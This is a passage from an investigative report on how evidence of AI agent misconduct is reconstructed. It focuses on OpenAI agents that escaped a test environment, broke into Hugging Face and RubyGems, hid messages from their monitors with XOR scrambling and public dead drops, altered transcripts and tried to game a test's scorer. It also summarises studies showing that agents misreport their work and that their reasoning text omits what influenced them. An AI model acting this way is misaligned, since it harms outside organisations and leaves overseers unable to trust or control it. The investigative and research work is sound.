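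A third disagreement concerns the transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but OpenAI does not say that they do. Until it does, an investigator has reason to treat these transcripts as open to alteration.

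### The limits on what the investigators could examine

OpenAI chose the dates for the outside investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test had contributed. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's response, or possible attacks on other organisations.

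OpenAI said the dates were chosen because an agent first gained administrator rights over the repository on June 26 and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. But these dates excluded most of the period in which staff missed warning signs, as well as the days when agents had the most power to alter evidence. The agreed questions also left out three topics that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

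OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but the company allowed them to publish only 30 word for word. They had to paraphrase others, sometimes without being sure what a passage meant, so readers can't check many of the interpretations against the original words.

Wijk and colleagues respond to such concerns in their report, writing that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They also admit that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions on the seven questions and argue that bringing in independent researchers early is valuable, even while the company's own investigation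 is still changing.

This is a reasonable defence of the answers they gave, but it does not cover the questions they could not ask. The public depends on OpenAI to answer those. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies had called for a fuller account in July and that OpenAI had promised a technical report. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the published report, unlike the outside investigators' report, quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's accompanying blog post quotes some of it, but only in short extracts that the company selected.

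### OpenAI's wider review of its logs

OpenAI has since searched far more widely for similar behaviour, using AI monitors to examine the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and testing runs. In one training run that contributed to the internal research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, became more common.

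OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the July incident. This should help them find more behaviour of the same kind, but it provides little evidence of how well they detect anything unfamiliar. The first set of transcripts had a similar weakness, because OpenAI found it by searching for steps it already knew about. The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, because the company made that judgement after studying the incident in detail.

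The review found that other organisations were affected. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It began with cases in which agents may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website. Some agents had used exposed credentials, and others had posted unwanted material on outside sites. On September 25, OpenAI added that agents had sent training and test data to outside services.

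OpenAI's running account of the review, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, describes the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe activity of this kind the company has identified so far. As of the September update, OpenAI was still examining past activity and notifying organisations as it found them, and expected the work to take significant time.

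## What did others infer about the same agents from the traces left behind?

Investigators outside OpenAI worked from server logs, files the agents had left on public sites, and part of a log from a computer the agents had taken over. They had neither OpenAI's transcripts nor the agents' message board. The later account by Wijk and colleagues drew on the agents' own reasoning, so readers can check the others' inferences against it, although it has gaps and errors of its own.

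### How Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16, before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's. The disclosure attributes the break-in to an "autonomous agent framework" that ran thousands of actions "across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to help sort it. Commercial model providers blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

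Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model was behind the attack. It considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an open model that had none. Neither was correct, because the attack came from an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was testing with some safeguards turned off.

A much fuller timeline followed on July 27, and Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had taken over a code sandbox (a computer set up to run untrusted programs) belonging to another company's customer and used it as a base for the attack. While shutting the attack down, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox. It matched the entries to shell commands and then to its own records from the servers that process datasets.

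Comparing the two sets of logs helps establish the order of actions and whether they worked. A command in the sandbox must come before the request it causes at Hugging Face, and a command with no matching request may have failed. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13. It groups related actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging about three actions each, which don't represent separate agents.

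Many of the agents' messages were unreadable at first. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the agents split their data into chunks, compressed it and scrambled it with an operation called XOR. XOR compares each bit of the data with a bit of a secret key and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Applying the same key again restores the original:

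| | Bits |
|---|---|
| The letter H | 01001000 |
| Key | 01010101 |
| Scrambled | 00011101 |
| Scrambled, with the key applied again | 01001000 |

Once Hugging Face had reproduced the key, it could read traffic already in its logs. A simple text search had found only 25 percent of the secrets, such as passwords and tokens, that decoding revealed. The true share may be lower, because the company deciphered most but not all of the messages, and the rest may contain more secrets. The messages also carried sequence numbers and checksums, which an investigator can use to find missing or damaged pieces.

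The daily totals fit the inside account well.

| Date | Actions recovered | Hugging Face's description | What the inside records add |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escape from OpenAI's test environment; setting up a control channel | Agents use the outside sandbox for online research |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and ask for access to private datasets |
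| July 11 | 7,677 | Main push into the company's clusters and network | Hundreds of agents join the attack |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Moves through the internal network and source code | Many agents stop running at about 01:30 |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Data theft, attempts to keep access, clean-up | The remaining agents lose access |

Activity on the message board, which Hugging Face could not see, also peaked on July 11. But the two accounts differ about what the earliest actions were for. Hugging Face describes a two-stage campaign in which the agent first obtained a base and then used it to break in. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents took over the sandbox to get freer access to the internet, and used it for research before it became a base for the attack. The agents did not have working Hugging Face credentials until the next day. Hugging Face had recovered the actions correctly, but knowing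 the outcome made the early ones look more like steps in a plan than they were.

### What HiddenLayer could learn from one day of files

The agents also used public Hugging Face repositories as dead drops, places to leave tools and stolen data for later collection. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found two of these repositories during the attack. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) reports that the company's software listed 544 files and retrieved 510. The upload times run from 17:01 on July 11 to 01:38 on July 12.

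HiddenLayer therefore had 94 percent of the listed files but covered only 8 percent of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Even within that 8 percent, it could see only the activity that passed through these two repositories.

The files included four different programs for controlling compromised machines remotely, output from commands, and stolen documents. One document listed the settings of 55 parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. The agents had encrypted secrets and much of their reconnaissance with a public-key method, which is far harder to undo than XOR. However, they compressed many status messages without encrypting them, and HiddenLayer got most of its names for the systems involved from those messages.

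HiddenLayer was unusually specific about what it could not determine:

- what the encrypted files contained;
- why the agent had changed one container image (a packaged copy of a program and its files);
- what the agent's intent and motive were;
- why it had repeated so much work;
- where the files had come from, beyond the fact that HiddenLayer had collected them itself and found them consistent with one another.

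HiddenLayer also found no trace of the initial break-in, but warned that this did not mean the published account of it was wrong. The inside timeline supports that warning, because it shows that agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server at about 16:00, an hour before the earliest upload in HiddenLayer's set.

The last upload came within minutes of a large share of the agents stopping. That could be why the files end there, although other agents continued the attack for another day and may have moved to different repositories. The files alone can't show whether hundreds of agents suddenly stopped or one agent switched to another hiding place.

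### One agent or hundreds?

The three accounts give different answers to several basic questions.

| | Hugging Face, July 27 | HiddenLayer, July 31 | Wijk and colleagues, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | "The agent" | "An AI agent", possibly with several instances running in parallel | About 700 agents |
| Motive | Steal the solutions to the test | Apparently to obtain the solution to the test; the files cannot establish motive | Mainly learn how the scorer worked |
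| Repeated work | Not covered in the summary | Limited memory, with four possible causes | Many agents duplicating one another's work |

The biggest error was counting hundreds of agents as one attacker. They looked like one from Hugging Face's end because they shared an outside sandbox, stolen credentials and tools that they had posted for one another. Bitcoin tracers make a similar mistake when they treat two people who use the same key as one person.

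The volume of activity would not have exposed the mistake. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from the busiest day, an average of one every 11 seconds, and a single agent running scripts could plausibly work that fast. The 17,600 actions recovered in total don't include the agents' discussions on OpenAI's package server, where they introduced themselves by name.

It is unclear how firmly Hugging Face believed there was a single agent. Its first account mentioned a swarm of sandboxes, which was closer to the truth than the singular wording in its later timeline. Neither account presented the number of agents as a finding, and people often write "the attacker" without having established that there was only one. But the wording affects what investigators look for next. Anyone who took the singular literally would have asked OpenAI for one transcript, when the relevant activity was spread across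 hundreds.

HiddenLayer's files held better clues that several instances of the agent may have run in parallel. Four processes linked to different dead drops were running at the same time on one machine, and the agent had written the same procedure for gaining access to a cluster at least three times. One agent can start several processes, so this was not proof. HiddenLayer named parallel instances as one possibility but did not settle on an explanation, and its evidence did not support a firmer conclusion.

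### Stealing answers or studying the scorer?

All the accounts agree that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Hugging Face went further and wrote that it believed the agent wanted to "steal the test solutions". The strongest evidence was that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym.

Those datasets fit the other explanation too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents wanted to see earlier test runs because the runs might reveal how the scorer worked. Many of the agents already knew how to generate the right flag, so they had little need for a solution.

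Some of HiddenLayer's files support the same inference. One set of five stolen files came from an AI agent's earlier security test and included feedback from the program that had checked its answers. A later tool searched the whole cluster for several terms, including the name of the group that publishes the test's grading service. HiddenLayer summarised the agent's apparent goal as obtaining the solution to the test, much as Hugging Face had. Its description of the search tool is broader, referring only to clues that could help the agent pass. This wording fits the evidence better, because the files would be useful both for copying a solution and for fooling a scorer.

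HiddenLayer was also puzzled that the tools examined stored disk backups, start-up records and a database, which went far beyond what a search for answers would require. The message board partly explains this, though nobody could have worked out the explanation from the tools alone. One of the main coordinating agents, PHASEONE[big], hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also be running the programs that the agents had been told to attack, in which case agents could replace those programs with easier versions. It assigned other agents to look for a connection, and they found none.

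OpenAI and the inside investigators still differ over which motive mattered more. In the transcripts that the inside investigators checked, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. Fortune's (2026) suggestion that the models might not have considered their work cheating therefore looks wrong. Fortune also reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That is a reasonable reading of the commands, but commands seldom show whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule.

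### Poor memory or many agents?

HiddenLayer noticed that the agent wasted a lot of effort. It ran one exploit against six copies of the same service within six minutes and got the same result each time. It guessed file names one after another when it could have listed the folder. When several copies of its own software were running, it shut down the one it was using and started another, leaving the duplicates alone.

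HiddenLayer concluded that the agent had great ability but "limited memory and no coherent strategy". It listed four possible causes: a limit on how much text the model could consider at once, sandboxes that reset between runs, several instances working in parallel, and training that rewarded only the outcome.

Inside records strongly support two of these causes. Hundreds of agents were working in parallel, and PHASEONE[big] complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts". Container resets also interrupted agents and wiped recent work. Some repetition may have been useful, since agents reproduced one another's discoveries to confirm that they worked. The other two causes could also have contributed, but the published evidence doesn't measure how much each of the four mattered.

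The agents did have a coherent strategy, contrary to the claim that they had none. They divided the attack into specialised "lanes", and coordinators gave out assignments. They also developed signals for telling others to hold or stop, although these did not always prevent conflicts. An investigator with only the files would see the repeated commands but not the strategy or the attempts to manage the duplication, which were on the message board.

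### Attributing the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents

Outsiders could search the whole public internet, which gave them one advantage over the companies. In early September 2026, researchers reported that AI agents had turned DSEWiki, an obscure German programming wiki, into a message board. The agents had been doing timed research tasks, and OpenAI meant to let them read the web but not write to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* puts the number of edits at 15,000. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found similar traces on other sites.

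One of those volunteers, the independent German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, found signs of agents on RubyGems, where programmers share packages of code in the Ruby language. The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, then investigated and reported its findings in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026).

The attack was already public. Agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on May 11 and 12, and RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days. Security companies examined the packages at the time but could not work out their purpose. The packages collected public documents from British local government websites. RubyDoc.info, a separate site, ran the code inside a package when it automatically built the documentation, so an agent without normal web access could use that site to fetch a page. By September, researchers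 had the same evidence from the packages but had since learned of agents that did web research under similar restrictions.

Kitts and colleagues had only the public packages and conversations with the two affected sites. They base the attribution on three kinds of evidence. Willison (2026) explains the overlap with the wiki agents in a blog post with the same title.

| Evidence | What it supports | How else it could arise |
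|---|---|---|
| Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, rated the tested packages 100 percent AI-generated | An AI model wrote the code | Another company's agents, or a person using an AI model |
| Hundreds of package names contain "oai", and 15 packages give it as the author | A connection with OpenAI | Anyone can choose these names |
| The packages sought similar documents to the wiki agents and used the same web service, r.jina.ai | The same kind of agent was doing the same kind of task | Another company's agents with a similar task |

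Willison finds the overlap with the wiki most convincing, because OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. The timing also supports the connection, since Kitts and colleagues first saw agents try to edit a public wiki on May 11, the day the flood of packages began. Deliberate imitation is unlikely, because nobody publicly connected the wiki activity with OpenAI until September.

The names are weaker evidence than their number suggests because many follow a pattern, such as "oaibx" followed by seven digits, and one script may have produced dozens of them. Many of the 2,000 packages may also lack the label. Connecting those to OpenAI depends on their similarity to the others, so a few packages by somebody else could be included by mistake.

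Still, the three kinds of evidence together make the attribution strong, and later reporting supports it. According to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI employees realised the company's AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective found the activity. Willison had asked whether OpenAI had failed to find the attack in its logs or had found it and kept quiet. If the two people are right, OpenAI had failed to find it, even though it had the agents' own records and the outsiders who recognised the activity had a few thousand public files.

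*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the agents' tasks were benign. This fits the evidence, since collecting public council documents is harmless. But the complaint was about how the agents carried out those tasks. Some packages tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until more than two months later. Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether any of these attempts succeeded or why the agents chose this approach, because the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records.

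### Probing of Hugging Face in May

In September, Wiedermann-Möller also found activity by OpenAI's agents from nearly two months before the break-in. He told Reuters that the agents had taken over two users' accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers from May 13. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing the network for ways in, but found no sign that they had succeeded.

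OpenAI's August report had described an event on the same date. According to that report, one agent in a training run needed a protein database file and looked for it using a Hugging Face token that was already exposed on the internet. The report also says that on May 26 agents used six exposed tokens to create a repository, and one agent then set up a web proxy, a program that fetches pages on a user's behalf.

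| | OpenAI's report on May 13 | Wiedermann-Möller's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Access | One exposed token | Two compromised accounts |
| Activity | Searching for a file | Sending unusual files to Hugging Face's servers |
| Apparent purpose | Completing a biology task | Looking for weaknesses |

OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Möller flagged. It is unclear from the reply whether these were the same event. An agent that failed to find its file might have started testing the servers, in which case both descriptions could be accurate and OpenAI's would be incomplete. Alternatively, separate agents could have used exposed credentials on the same day.

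Two outside experts, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, agreed that the agents were OpenAI's. Hegel said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Both experts were comparing the same evidence with the same earlier incidents, so their agreement would carry more weight if one of them had used a different source, such as OpenAI's network records.

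Similar behaviour also isn't enough to show that two incidents belonged to one operation. OpenAI and the outside researchers both said they had found no evidence that the May probing was part of the July attack, even though the odd files from May look like an early rehearsal for the specially constructed datasets that the July agents used against Hugging Face. The two may be connected less directly. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the July activity trained during the period when agents had unintended internet access and a message board. The model could have learned habits from that training even if no agent in July knew what others had tried in May.

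## Can the agent's own account fill the gaps?

The outsiders who studied OpenAI's agents could often work out what the agents had done but not why. Agents write about their own work, and that text may explain why they acted or mention an action that no other record contains. An investigator may have the reasoning text the agent wrote while acting, the summary it wrote when it finished, and its answers to later questions.

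### How an agent produces an account of its work

A language model writes all three accounts by predicting text from its context, which is the text the harness has supplied and the model has written so far. It has no separate recording of its actions.

Reasoning text usually comes before the action it concerns. It can influence that action because it is part of the context from which the model generates its next tool call. But the model makes much of the choice in its activations, the numbers it calculates internally for each piece of text, and the reasoning text need not include every influence on that choice.

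The model writes its final summary from whatever its context still contains at the end of the task. In a long session, the harness may have replaced the early steps with a shorter version. If a subagent did some of the work, the main agent may have only the subagent's report. An error in the shortened version or the report can pass into the final summary.

If someone asks the agent about its work in the same session, the model answers from the same context. In a new session, it has no information about the earlier work unless someone supplies the transcript or the harness loads memory files. If it answers from the transcript, it is interpreting the log and can't add events that the log lacks. Without the transcript, its answer is a guess about what such a model would probably have done.

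### How often do summaries misreport the work?

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025, reports that the OpenAI model often claimed to have run code in conversations where it had no tool for doing so. When one user asked for a large prime number, o3 supplied a number and claimed to have tested it with a program.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents with working tools make false claims of this kind. They asked agents to review sets of files, for example to check mathematical proofs or look for security flaws in a billing service. Eleven models attempted five such tasks 20 times each. A twelfth refused three of the tasks and attempted the other two 20 times each, bringing the total to 1,140 runs. The files were small enough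 for every model to read in full.

A program checked each transcript to see which files the agent had read. It leniently counted a file as read if the transcript contained even one line that appeared in no other file. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (68 percent). An AI judge then compared the agent's final report with the list of unread files.

| Model | Runs with unread files | Falsely claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
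|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 774 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

These figures limit how much an investigator can learn from a claim of completeness. Agents read something from every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Even if all 366 agents had reported a complete review, the share of such claims that were true would have been only

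$$\frac{366}{366 + 409} \approx 47\%.$$

An agent's claim that it opened every file raises the chance that it did by at most 15 percentage points, from 32 percent without any report. An agent's failure to mention a gap is also weak evidence that there was none, particularly for Grok-4.6.

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all agent work. They designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably lead agents to make false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer.

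Reports about delegated work were no more dependable. In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them led agents to open more files overall. But when reviews with subagents were still incomplete, agents failed to disclose this in 83 to 100 percent of reports, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

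Misreporting is common in ordinary programming too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from a random sample of real sessions between developers and agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 percent) and three or more in 57.

Yang and colleagues separately categorized 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. A claim could fall into more than one category.

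| Problem | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated what the work achieved | 235 (69%) | An agent reported "Done" after sending changes to the wrong copy of a project |
| Misdescribed an observation | 45 (13%) | An agent reported 14 unfinished tasks when there were ten |
| Gave an unsupported or incorrect technical explanation | 42 (12%) | An agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it as the cause |
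| Credited work or information to the wrong thing | 28 (8%) | An agent reported a new version "deployed and healthy" when the health check concerned the old one |

In many of these cases, the agent had really edited the files, run the checks or sent the changes. Only 13 of the claims, about 4 percent, misreported the history of its actions. But each case began with a user who noticed a problem, and users are more likely to notice broken software than a command that never ran, so the sample can't show that summaries are reliable about actions and unreliable about results. Smyth and colleagues checked directly for actions that agents claimed but never performed, and found many.

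### Do agents correct themselves when questioned?

Questioning can produce more false detail. When the user pointed out that o3's number was not prime, the model blamed an error in copying it from the program, although there had been no program. Asked for the original number, it replied that the number was lost because it had closed the program.

The cases that Yang and colleagues collected turned out better, partly because many agents went back to the evidence. The user who asked how the count of unfinished tasks had jumped from 6 to 14 got a corrected total after the agent listed the folder again and counted six old tasks and four new ones. The new listing made the agent's second answer more reliable. Anyone with access to the folder could have made the same correction without asking the agent.

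An admission can be mistaken too. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, but could not classify 56 of them because the records did not show the state of the work. Agents may have made some of these admissions only because the user objected.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training a model to report, after it answers, whether it broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts. The training rewards this confession for honesty, separately from the original answer, so that admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

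The method made models much more likely to admit errors. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93 percent of its hallucinations, but in about 22 percent of its confessions it had not hallucinated. (Both figures are approximate because the four outcomes add up to 95.3 percent.) These tests concerned facts rather than actions, so they don't show how well a model can report what it did through tools. A model also won't confess to something it doesn't recognise as wrong, so the method is less useful for finding unauthorised actions that the agent considered part of its task.

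### Does reasoning text mention what influenced the model?

Researchers usually test reasoning text by adding a hint to a question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical design. A model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then randomly select an option the model did not pick and add a hint for it before the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning text mentions the hint.

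Suppose the model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those 200. Its score is 25 percent. The other 800 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them. Some models change their answers from one run to the next even without a hint, so a few of the 200 switches may be coincidences.

Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. When the hint suggested that the answer came from unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Anthropic also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time,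 but in most of the settings they mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer models and compared how often they mentioned hints in their reasoning text and in their final answers. Three models almost always mentioned the hints in one and almost never in the other, so an investigator's result depends greatly on which text they have.

| Model | Mentioned the hint in its reasoning text | Mentioned the hint in its answer |
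|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

An investigator whose log contains only these models' final answers would miss nearly every acknowledgement. The same problem can arise when a provider supplies only a summary of the reasoning, because the summary may leave out the relevant sentence.

The scores also depend on the scorer. Across all the models in *Lie to Me*, an AI judge rated 69.7 percent of the reasoning faithful, while a program that combined text matching with another model rated 82.6 percent faithful. The two scorers disagreed most about hints that appealed to the user's opinion or to consistency. Both figures are far above Anthropic's from 2025, but the studies used different models and scoring methods, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

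Researchers also disagree about what a low score means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw a model's attention to option B, and the model might then find a good argument for B and choose B because of it. Its written reasoning would give that argument accurately but omit the hint that led the model to look for it. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning.

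The tests show that reasoning text often leaves out a cause, so a motive missing from the text is only weak evidence that the model did not have it. A clearly stated plan can still be informative, because a score of 25 percent does not mean that three-quarters of the text is false, and it does not measure whether the model correctly describes the command it is about to run.

Reasoning text may become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model plans an action without writing the plan down, even a complete transcript will not contain the plan.

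### When an agent's account is useful

The strongest reason to use these accounts is that tool logs rarely show what an agent was trying to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A command log can show that a model broke into a system, but not whether the model thought the target was part of the simulation. The reasoning text may contain evidence of that.

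Investigators can also use an agent's reasoning text to decide where to look for evidence. If an agent wrote that it would copy a file to a particular server, an investigator knows whose logs to request, even if the agent's log ends before the copy. The plan alone doesn't prove that the agent carried it out. In the July 2026 incident, agents' reasoning also helped investigators interpret messages that were unintelligible by themselves.

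Investigators can check many claims against other records, and software can do part of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to list the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the transcript up to that point. They tested it on 2,356 claims that people had labelled. It found 87 percent of the claims labelled false or unsupported, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged had that label. When the researchers asked the same model to find such claims without FaithDetector, the figures were 60 and 79 percent.

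An investigator can be too strict in checking an agent's account, as one of FaithDetector's false alarms shows. An agent reported that installing some software packages had created a particular file. The transcript showed that the file did not exist beforehand and the installation had succeeded. The command normally creates that file, so the human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector rejected it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

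This method needs a record to compare the claim with, but an investigator most wants the agent's account where the record is missing. If the harness failed to log a test run, a true report of that run looks as unsupported as an invented one. An investigator could use the share of the agent's checkable claims that are true to estimate the accuracy of the others, but this estimate may be wrong because agents may be more accurate about work they finished than about work they skipped.

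A specific detail can be better evidence than a general claim. Suppose an agent reports that it uploaded a file and received the confirmation number 7F39C2, but its log has no record of the upload. If the service has a record of an upload with that number, the agent almost certainly had access to the service's response. A statement such as "I uploaded the file" would give the investigator no such number to check.

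Training can also change how reliable these accounts are. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. A model trained with such a grader may get a higher reward for claiming to have finished than for admitting that it hasn't. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that easy training tasks could make accounts unreliable. If the model always does what it reports during training, the rewards can't teach it the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished, and the difference appears only when it meets a harder task.

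OpenAI reported reducing the problem in o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change, but 94 percent of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that a fix for one kind of false report will prevent another, although the study can't show how those models would have behaved without such training.

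### Can investigators read the model's internal activity?

Activations might supply what the written accounts leave out. Anthropic describes research that found an internal workspace in Claude holding thoughts that do not appear in its output. But logs rarely include activations, and Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that storing everything a model calculates is not feasible.

An investigator can recover many of the model's activations later by running the same model on the same text, because they are largely determined by the text and the model's weights, which are its fixed internal settings. This requires the weights, as well as the exact prompt and the full reasoning text, which logs often lack. If someone has altered the transcript, rerunning the model will produce activations that never occurred in the original run.

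Investigators of the July 2026 incident could not do this for the main research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Henry searched the reports by OpenAI and by the outside investigators and found no mention of activations or of interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

Even with the activations, an investigator has only long lists of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn them into text. They start with two copies of the model under study and train them together:

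1. The first copy receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and produces a new activation $\hat{h}$.
3. The training rewards both copies for making $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$.

The second copy can reconstruct the activation only if the description carries information about it. But training does not directly reward the description for being true or easy to understand. Suppose the first copy writes "a nurse in Ohio is asking about a medical test", but nothing in the conversation concerns Ohio. If the second copy uses only the words "nurse" and "medical test", the false detail does not harm the reconstruction, and training may leave it in.

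Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found the descriptions useful when Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not written this anywhere. The researchers supported their case studies with other methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a model with deliberately introduced faults.

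That kind of independent support matters because a plausible description can still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several common methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing for the explanations to describe. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations and reporting the uncertainty.

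Researchers can test whether an internal signal matters by changing it and seeing whether the model behaves differently. Henry recounts an example from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took a harmful action in none of 100 tempting scenarios, but in over 80 percent of them it wrote that it might be in a test. Researchers identified patterns in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion and suppressed them. With some of these patterns suppressed, the model took the harmful action up to 8 or 9 percent of the time, while random changes of the same kind had no such effect. This is good evidence that the patterns influenced its behaviour, although Anthropic thought recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles.

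By December 2026, Anthropic was basing monitors of its deployed models on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey judged them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An investigator has the same reason to treat the text these tools produce as a lead and look for other evidence. Even an accurate description would show only what the model was representing at one step. If it showed that the model intended to send a credential, the investigator would still need a record from the network or the receiving server to confirm that the credential had been sent.

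## Which additional records narrow the uncertainty most?

An additional record helps an investigator only if its contents depend on what the agent did. In the earlier example, an agent may have sent a credential to an outside server without its harness logging it. Suppose the investigator starts with a 1 percent probability that the agent sent the credential, and can get one more record. The table uses invented figures for how often each record would contain a sign of the send.

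| Additional record | Sign appears if the agent sent it | Sign appears if it did not | Probability of a send after a sign | Probability after no sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the harness log | Never | Never | No sign possible | 1% |
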